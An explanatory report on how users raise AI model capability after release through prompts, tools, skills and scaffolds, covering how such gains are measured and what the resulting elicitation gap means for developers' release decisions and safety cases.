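# How Users Find More Capability in AI Models After Release, and What That Means for Risk

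## Why can people do more with a model months after its release?

Elicitation means drawing out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers do some of this when they test a new model before release, and users do much more afterwards. Users try different instructions, connect the model to other software, and write down and share procedures that work. This lets them finish a wider range of tasks, often without any change to the model itself. Most of this growth is useful, but it also makes safety decisions harder, because a developer decides whether to release a model based on what its own testers could get the model to do.

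A spreadsheet task shows how the growth happens. Suppose a user wants to turn files of population and income data into an Excel workbook with a pivot table (a summary table that Excel can regroup and recalculate). When the user types the request into a plain chat window, the model replies with sensible advice and perhaps some code, but it doesn't produce the workbook.

That chat is invented, but the task is real. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 pairings of a model with agent software. Every pairing had a terminal, a command line through which the model could run programs and save files. With the terminal alone, and three runs for each pairing, the average pass rate was 1.9%, or 1 success in 54 runs. The models loaded the data correctly and then failed at the pivot table. OpenAI's Codex, for example, reshaped the data by hand, which left the workbook without any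 pivot-table object, and it failed 10 of 23 checks. When the model's working folder also contained step-by-step instructions for creating pivot tables with a particular Python library, the pass rate was 40.7%, or 22 successes in 54 runs.

A user who checks the workbook and reruns the job if it is broken would do better still. Two tries would yield at least one working pivot table about 65% of the time if the tries were independent and all the pairings equally good. The pairings differ, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. This is also a favorable case, since the written procedure made results worse on 13 of the benchmark's 87 tasks.

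Nobody retrained the models between the two conditions. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. The prompt, the tools and the scaffold changed. The prompt is the text the model receives. A tool is something outside the model that it can use, such as a terminal, a search engine or a calculator. A language model only takes in and puts out text (or, in some cases, images and sound), so it needs other software, called the scaffold, to carry its commands to the tools and bring back the results. The scaffold also gives the model some form of memory and runs it in a loop so it can take one action after another. Many engineers call it a harness, which means nearly the same thing.

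An agent is a model plus a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for programming. The smallest scaffold in the study is about 100 lines of Python, containing a loop, a single tool, a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported results on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the models and dates differ. One programmer can therefore build or change a working scaffold.

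Small changes to a scaffold can determine whether a model completes a task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares Kimi K3's runs on the same image-editing task in two scaffolds. The image editor hung in both runs. One scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message, and the model recovered and passed. The other had no time limit, so the model received nothing to react to and failed.

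The written procedure in the spreadsheet case is a skill, a shareable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. The main file is ordinary text. One published example, *Skillsbench flood-detection*, explains when high water counts as a flood, gives a few lines of code for turning quarter-hourly readings into daily maximums, and lists common mistakes such as mixing up feet and meters. All of this would be familiar to a hydrologist. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. For example, a server for a company's calendar could let an agent look up and book appointments. Of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine support skills and eight support MCP, so a user can often load the same skill or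 server into several of them.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without skills and, in a sample of them, labeled what the skill had contributed. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the skill helped the agent follow a more reliable order of setup steps, tool calls and checks. It mainly supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. This suggests that the models already had much of the ability but could not use it reliably, which may be why a few pages of text can help a model that has read much of the internet. The pivot-table skill may be closer to the exception, since the models seem not to have known that part of the library well.

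Li and colleagues tested, with three pairings, whether a model could write the procedure for itself, which would make it available on the first day. Each agent first wrote its own skills, and a fresh session then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skill at all. The second session often never opened the files, which partly explains the drop and means the result is not a clean test of how well models write instructions. Still, the procedures that helped came from people's prior experience of the work, and those people need time to find out where a new model goes wrong.

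### Five kinds of enhancement

Tools, skills and repeated tries are all post-training enhancements, the term Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that improve a model after its main training. These techniques usually cost little compared with that training. Davidson and colleagues sort them into five kinds and compare the improvements by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same result, a measure they call the compute-equivalent gain.

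New tools are the most familiar reason people can do more with a model after its release. *E-Bench* (2026) compares models on the same office-style and product tasks with and without a tool for running code. On tasks where a model steadily used the code tool, it made far fewer calls to other tools and often scored higher, because one block of code can replace a long chain of single requests.

Prompting enhancements change only the model's input text. In chain-of-thought prompting, the classic example, the user shows the model a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson and colleagues note that on a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) improved more with this technique than with an increase in size to 540 billion parameters. Developers have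 since trained many models to reason this way without the examples, so a technique that users apply to one model can be built into later ones.

Davidson and colleagues describe a scaffold called Language Agent Tree Search, which has a model try several actions, test the results, reflect on what failed and continue from the most promising branch. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 outscored the newer GPT-4, which had only a basic prompt, on a set of short programming problems. The scaffold appeared after both models were in use. They estimate that it multiplied the computation needed for each answer by about 80.

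A fourth kind chooses among solutions. The simplest version is majority voting, where the model answers the same question many times and the user takes the most common answer. A more elaborate version adds a verifier, a second model that rates the answers.

The last kind is better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on far fewer examples than the original training used. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) describes a case in which written procedures guided the creation of training examples for a 9-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the model solved problems it had failed before, without seeing the procedures, because its weights now encoded the know-how.

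How many of these enhancements a user can apply depends on their access to the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and the user sends prompts and receives answers. That is enough for prompting, scaffolding and majority voting, which require no training. It is now usually enough for tools too. Several of the tool enhancements in the 2023 survey required fine-tuning (one took about 0.1% of the original training compute), but developers now commonly train models to call tools before release, so the user only has to connect them. A custom verifier requires fine-tuning a model, though not necessarily the one that writes the answers. To use better training data, a user needs either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which some developers offer for some hosted models on terms they set. Users can apply all five kinds of enhancement to an open-weight model, whose weights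 anyone can download.

### A changed model and changed use of it

When people report that a model has become more capable since it came out, they may be describing quite different events.

In the first case, users have learned to make better use of a model whose weights haven't changed since release. A user who went back to the old prompt and scaffold would get roughly the old results.

A developer may also have changed the model. It can update the model behind a hosted service, sometimes under the same name and without an announcement, and a user who sees better answers cannot easily tell whether the model or their own technique has improved. Even a known change of version causes problems for researchers. Jiang and colleagues lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex partway through their study and used GPT-5.4 for the last part. They did not compare scores across the two parts, because either the model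 or the skills could have caused a difference.

Anyone with the hardware can train an open-weight model further, but the result is a new model, even if it keeps the old name. The introductory website AISafety.info makes the same distinction by defining scaffolding as code built around a model, which typically excludes fine-tuning and other changes to the model's internals.

Finally, developers train models to refuse certain requests. Getting around a refusal changes which requests the model will answer, whereas elicitation concerns how well it can do the task.

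Why people can do more with a model months after its release is mainly a question of how they make better use of fixed weights. The line between this and further training isn't sharp. Testers count light fine-tuning as elicitation because a short training run can bring out an ability that the weights already nearly had, but nobody has a precise rule for when training adds an ability rather than bringing one out.

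### What a test on release day measures

A release decision covers whether a developer makes a model available, to whom, in what form and with which safeguards. To support this decision, the developer may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even when its capabilities are well elicited. This argument is convenient because if a model cannot help with an attack, it matters much less whether its refusals and the developer's monitoring would stop an attacker.

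Since measurements are imperfect, a developer can also keep a safety margin, which some sources call a safety buffer, between the capability it measured and the level it judges dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an early example. Under that policy, a model passed a test task if it succeeded in 10% of its tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Protective measures would then start well before the model could do the dangerous work reliably.

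A test measures a model's weights together with the prompts, tools and scaffold that the testers had at the time. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi K2.7 scored 8.3 on one benchmark with the least suitable of four scaffolds and 54.0 with the best. A tester who had only the least suitable one would have reported 8.3 in good faith. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do when better elicited. Its size is unknown on release day because part of it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. If the pivot table task had been dangerous, the 1.9% pass rate would have seemed like sound evidence that the model couldn't do it, until someone wrote a short guide to a Python library that raised the rate.

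AISafety.info concludes that testers should push a model as hard as they can, because users will. Davidson and colleagues agree that evaluators should use the best enhancements available, but add that even then the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. This second point is the bigger problem for a release decision, because more effort can bring careless testing up to the standard of today's best methods, but testers can't use methods that haven't been developed yet.

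The risk lasts for as long as people use the model. The developer of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it and restrict or withdraw access if a new technique proves dangerous, which is why Davidson and colleagues think that good monitoring could reduce the need for a large margin. The developer of an open-weight model loses those options once people have downloaded the weights. An inability argument for such a model therefore has to hold against the scaffolds and skills that people will write for as long as copies remain in use.

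## How is the gain from better elicitation measured?

Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks on a test with one scaffold and 55% with a new one. The simplest measure of the improvement is the difference between the two scores, which is 15 percentage points. Published comparisons often report this difference. For example, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software repairs under light elicitation and 62.2% under heavier elicitation, a difference of about 29 points.

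Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across tests, because moving from 40% to 45% removes one failure in twelve, while moving from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Normalized gain divides the improvement by the room that was left. The new scaffold cut the invented model's failure rate from 60% to 45%, so the normalized gain is 25%. The same calculation gives 44% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 40% for the written procedure in the pivot-table task. Near the top of a scale, small changes in score produce large changes in normalized gain. For a model that already scores 96%, one more success in a hundred tasks, which could be luck, is also a normalized gain of 25%.

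Both units stay inside the test, whereas compute-equivalent gain compares the improvement with extra training. If an unaided model needs five times the training compute to reach 55%, the new scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p\*, of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
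3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model would need to reach p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers trained all the models efficiently, so that no training run using less compute would have reached the same performance. If the larger comparison model was badly trained, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the estimated gain is too high.

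The third step is the hardest because nobody trains a large model just to evaluate a prompt. Researchers can instead look for an existing larger model that the enhanced one beats, or fit a curve to the scores of several unaided models and extend it. The simplest curve assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, s. An improvement of g points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/s). In the invented example, g is 15 and s is about 21.5, so the gain is about 5. If tenfold compute added only 10 points on that test, the same scaffold's 15-point improvement would have a gain of about 32, and if it added 5 points, the gain would be 1,000. A very large figure can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that more training hardly helps on that test.

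### Cost and task length

Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the computation needed to run the enhanced model. One way to include it is to fix a score and compare how much computation each method uses to reach it. Davidson and colleagues discuss AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs for each contest problem and submits a few. A version with 284 million parameters and a million candidates beat a version with 8.7 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the extra candidates is above 100. But the small model wrote 1,000 times as many programs and was only about 31 times smaller. If the computation for each program is proportional to the model's size, the small model used roughly 33 times as much computation per problem. That might be acceptable to someone who wants one answer but too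 expensive for a company with a million customers.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments, reports a single gain in several units. A more elaborate scaffold made Claude Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with the computing power available for experiments, which equals 1.4 months of progress on the benchmark's trend. The scaffold also raised total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have had no effect or reduced efficiency. The multiplier isn't directly comparable to a compute-equivalent gain, because it measures compute for experiments rather than compute for training.

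The last unit is the change in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Testers estimate how long skilled people need for tasks of many lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A new scaffold that moves this point from one hour to two has doubled the horizon. The evaluation organization METR uses this unit to compare scaffolds. In its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two well-known coding scaffolds did no better than METR's own defaults.

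Time horizons are intuitive, but estimates of them are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter who appears to speak for METR says that most of this width comes from uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally still significant. The same should apply to differences between two scaffolds tested on the same tasks. The shortage of long tasks is a harder problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, which leaves little room to detect what a better scaffold adds to the strongest models.

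The horizon also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models' estimated horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks, measured at a stricter 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. But performance on a health benchmark leveled off within the usual budget. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a curve of performance against compute. Without one, a scaffold that merely runs for longer can be mistaken for a better-designed one, and some of the 15 points in the invented example might be available to anyone who pays for more tokens.

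### The 2023 survey

When Davidson and colleagues applied compute-equivalent gain to fourteen examples in December 2023, most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Davidson and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 30 in a summary of the work. The one-time cost, mostly for fine-tuning, was usually below 1% of the original training compute. The cost of each answer ranged from unchanged to 100 times as much or more. Four of their entries show the spread:

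| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | Above 20 on tests of facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Language Agent Tree Search | Above 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 |
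| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |

These figures are rough and come from older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Davidson and colleagues based them on other people's papers, not their own experiments, looking for cases where a small enhanced model beat a large plain one. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. They estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train. Since the smaller one did better, the gain from the verifier must be equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

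So 26 is a lower bound for one test, not for verifiers in general. Researchers tend to publish results on tests where their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest figure they found for each benchmark. Toolformer had a gain above 20 on some tests but no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

Estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting vary widely. The figure of 9 comes from the PaLM comparison, and the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from a different group of models, which they expected to be better trained. On seven of eight datasets, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2, partly because the newer tests involved less mathematics. On the eighth, the formula gave 0.05, which would mean the technique did great damage, even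 though it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. The formula gave this result because, without the technique, that model had scored below the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted curve sloped downward.

Curve-fitting can also overestimate the gain. On a set of multi-step questions, Language Agent Tree Search scored 39 points more than an older scaffold. GPT-4 scored only 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on the same questions, with an estimated ten times the training compute. Based on a curve with just those two data points, the gain from the newer scaffold is equivalent to about 400 times the training compute. The same method gave a figure of 1,200,000 times for a fine-tuned mathematics model with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

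For many agent tasks, the gain can't be calculated this way. A language model without tools can't run a chemistry robot however much compute its developer uses for training, so C′ doesn't exist. This is a serious limit because much of what users add after release is tools and scaffolds for such tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but found little data for this in 2023.

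The gain can also change with the size of the model. The result may then depend on whether one measures how much more compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one, or how much less an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of training methods, handles this by treating the gain as a function of compute and reporting its value at a stated scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separately estimates how much less compute developers need for a given capability and how much more capability they get from a given amount of compute.

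Finally, the survey can't show how much several enhancements achieve together, because few of the papers it used reported results for techniques both alone and in combination. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns. If the gains multiplied instead, a handful of entries from the table would together give a gain in the tens of thousands.

### Gains that are already in the weights

Developers have since trained several of the surveyed techniques into their models, so users can't get the same gain from them again. Teaching a model to follow instructions produced one of the largest gains in the survey, above 3,900 when measured by how often human judges preferred its answers, though it added nothing on many other tests. Davidson and colleagues already called it standard practice in 2023, and tool use is now standard too.

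The clearest case is chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. A comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with results between 1 and 100. About half of the Claude gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on little data and on guesses about which model was based on which, but considers them fairly strong evidence of a large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

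A model trained to reason step by step does so without being asked. Users can still pay for longer reasoning, however. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.0 used experiments more efficiently as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to maximum. Users can also still apply majority voting and separate verifiers, since these work on finished answers, but the survey's figures may be too high for current models because they come from models that reasoned much less. Developers may also train models to use other techniques, as they did with chain-of-thought. In an August 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predict that developers will train agents to work together, whereas many multi-agent systems now depend on elaborate prompts.

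All this means we should expect a smaller gain from old techniques on a new model. The expected gain on an older open-weight model stays the same, because its weights lack the later training.

### An attempt at a yearly rate

Deciding whether to release a model requires some idea of how fast gains accumulate, and the survey gives only a list. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a rate from that list in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They did the work for SaferAI, which produces quantitative risk assessments, and wanted to know how much a fixed model would improve in the years after someone published or stole its weights.

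The researchers first adjusted each gain to fit an "average task", an imagined average of the tasks that matter for forecasting risk. They lowered the gain from a web-browsing tool from about 20 on question answering to 8, because they thought it would help less on other tasks. They then guessed how much each technique would add to earlier ones of the same kind. Showing a model solved examples had an adjusted gain of 26. Chain-of-thought prompting had an adjusted gain of 3, but they multiplied the 26 by only the square root of 3, for a combined gain of 45.

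To combine the five kinds of enhancement, they multiplied the totals together after raising the second largest to the power 0.6, the third largest to 0.36, and so on. The last totals in their table are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these directly would give a gain of about 860 million, while their formula gives about 45,000. The choice of exponent, which they call arbitrary, therefore matters more than any single entry.

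A line through the combined totals rose tenfold a year. Other exponents that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible gave rates from about 4-fold to about 40-fold a year. They asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and their main conclusion was that the existing data could not support a forecast.

The survey's guesses about how gains combine had almost no evidence behind them, and one of the few available checks went against them. Language Agent Tree Search was expected to make an older scaffold, ReAct, redundant, but on one benchmark the two gains multiplied almost perfectly. The computation used per answer had also grown over the period, so some of the apparent progress in technique came from using more computation. Language Agent Tree Search multiplied it by about 168, according to its creators, which was twice the survey's estimate. The data also came from many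 different models, although the question was about a single model over time.

Lifland and colleagues also lost confidence in the unit. They doubted that even a far larger model without internet access could beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. They also thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, so gains on a fixed model must eventually reach a limit, which a straight trend line doesn't show. They recommended that researchers hold the model fixed, try combinations of enhancements, and track raw performance on tests relevant to danger.

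*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a second estimate, Anthropic's informal view that post-training enhancements add a further threefold improvement in efficiency each year. This is slightly below the bottom of the SaferAI range. It isn't a measurement either, and it seems to describe developers' progress across successive models, which could be faster or slower than users' progress with an old one.

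Researchers rarely measure the gain in the most obvious way, which is to keep working on one model for years and record how its scores rise. Aaron Scher explains that developers replace a flagship version after a few months and the underlying base model after a little under a year, and that there is little reason to keep improving prompts for a model when a better and cheaper one is available. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years.

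### What published evaluations leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models and found that most leave out the details needed to piece together a trend without such experiments. They searched a large research index for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that evaluate a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

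One study compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available on the date of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by 4.07 points a year.

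The direction of this result is reliable, but its size depends on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52.

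Despite its name, the publication elicitation gap mainly reflects the choice of model. It relies on an index that has one score for each model, whatever prompts or tools the researchers used, so a paper that tested the newest model with poor prompts or tools would show no gap. The evidence on elicitation comes from counting what papers disclose. Of the full papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of those that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Only 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied.

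Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how such omissions might add up. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software-repair benchmark and apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, a poorer scaffold and no tools, which lower it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those three also changes the model, so the example can't show how much elicitation alone contributes. The disclosure rates are better supported. They matter for inability arguments because when a paper reports that AI failed at a task, a reader usually can't find out whether the model had the tools and settings that users have, and so can't tell how much the result would change with better elicitation.

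## How much more can the same model do with a better scaffold?

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run the same tasks with the same model weights and a different scaffold. Researchers have done this since at least 2024, and their results range from no measurable gain to gains of tens of percentage points.

METR published an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It gave 195 tasks, such as programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions, to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. METR first compared versions of the model using its simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% of the tasks. The version from June 2023 completed 30%, so OpenAI's own post-training had a large effect.

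METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. With these changes, the success rate was 38%, up from 30%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points.

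METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent. METR may have missed a larger gain, since it tried only some of the known techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. It may also have overestimated the effect of OpenAI's training, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

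Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of a simple loop called ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. A tester who used either as the baseline would have measured a larger gain, even though the best result would have been the same.

### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Companies have since put a lot of work into commercial scaffolds. In February 2026, METR tested whether this work increases the time horizons it measures. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and only the highest-rated action runs.

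Neither commercial scaffold clearly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the comparison on random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also considered whether Claude Code had too few tokens, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

These results apply to agents that work alone. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. METR also used a strong baseline for each model, since its preliminary data suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex might have gained more. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon,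 but a smaller gain could still be substantial.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026), Jason Starace found much larger differences. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another (Planner-Actor-Rater) divided the work among three roles, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

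The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software fault in Anthropic's service ended early. The full data include them as failures, which gives a gap of 14 points. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct. The 14-point gap would be correct if all 43 would have failed anyway, and the 28-point gap if they would have succeeded as often as the others. The true gap is probably somewhere between. Across the whole study, 348 of the 6,255 planned attempts are missing, all with Anthropic's models.

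To save money, Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for users who leave it on. The unequal tools are a bigger problem. The ReAct agents had a web browser instead of a search tool, and they had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them with each other is fairer. The table shows the success rates on the harder questions in the full data.

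| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan first, then execute | Gap between the two scaffolds with equal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 4 points |

Excluding the attempts that the software fault ended reduces the last gap for Opus to about 1 point. Much of its 28-point gain may therefore come from better tools. The gain still counts because users can change tools too, but it provides little evidence about whether planners and raters help. For Haiku and Gemini, the choice between the two structured scaffolds did matter, and the one that worked better for Haiku worked worse for Gemini.

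In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds of their own. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which the agent must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The full scaffold could compress a long history, retry a failed tool call and check its work, while the minimal one could do none of these. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points.

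Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their design favors that conclusion, because they chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built the minimal scaffold without ordinary safeguards. The gains themselves are more convincing, because all three models improved with each step up in scaffold, although each score is the average of only two runs.

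*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) compared three existing scaffolds on 642 software tasks and found smaller effects. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

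GLM-5.3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a larger effect. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had more room to improve. It solved 21 of 51 especially hard tasks with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. The researchers chose those tasks partly because models had failed them, which may exaggerate the difference.

### Cost and rankings on a shared leaderboard

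The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on a range of benchmarks, with many models run in more than one scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its data to compare a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, with scaffolds built mostly for a single benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases lowers the cost as much as roughly two years of progress would.

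This 100-fold difference is an extreme. Gundlach and colleagues base it on charts of the best accuracy available at each price in each scaffold, so it may compare different models. They also warn that many of their results depend on using this general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and that the specialized scaffolds may not work well outside their own benchmarks. On GAIA, switching to a specialized scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive, or both. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold in which models debug their own code consistently raised accuracy and cut costs.

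Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed the same leaderboard in October to see whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 when two scaffolds produce nearly the same ranking and close to 0 when one ranking says almost nothing about the other. With a large number of tasks, it is approximately

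V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit)).

V(model) is the variance in performance between models that persists across scaffolds. V(fit) is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. If the two are equal, the reliability is 0.5.

The estimates run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the overall reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

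CORE-Bench Hard has the most stable ranking, but Gundlach and colleagues also found some of the largest differences in cost on it. Both can be true because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the elicitation gap is small.

An average score can also hide changes in what a model can do. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold could let a model complete one dangerous task while its overall score stays the same.

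### Why the results differ

How much a study gains from a better scaffold depends largely on the scaffold it starts from. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models can improve a scaffold within a fixed budget. On GAIA, the average normalized gain was 0.310 when the models started from a stub that solved nothing. It fell to 0.163 when they started from OpenCode, which scored 0.475, and to 0.023 when they started from a working scaffold that scored 0.596. A benchmark of command-line tasks showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.309, 0.132 and 0.019. METR started from competent scaffolds and Zhang and colleagues from a deliberately bare one, which may explain why METR found no gain in 2026 while Zhang and colleagues found gains of 8.5 to 13 points.

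How much a better scaffold helps also depends on the task. To repair software, an agent has to read files, edit them and run tests. It can do all of this from a command line, so a very simple scaffold may provide most of what it needs. Web research depends more on the agent's search and browsing tools, which is consistent with the large gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds on GAIA.

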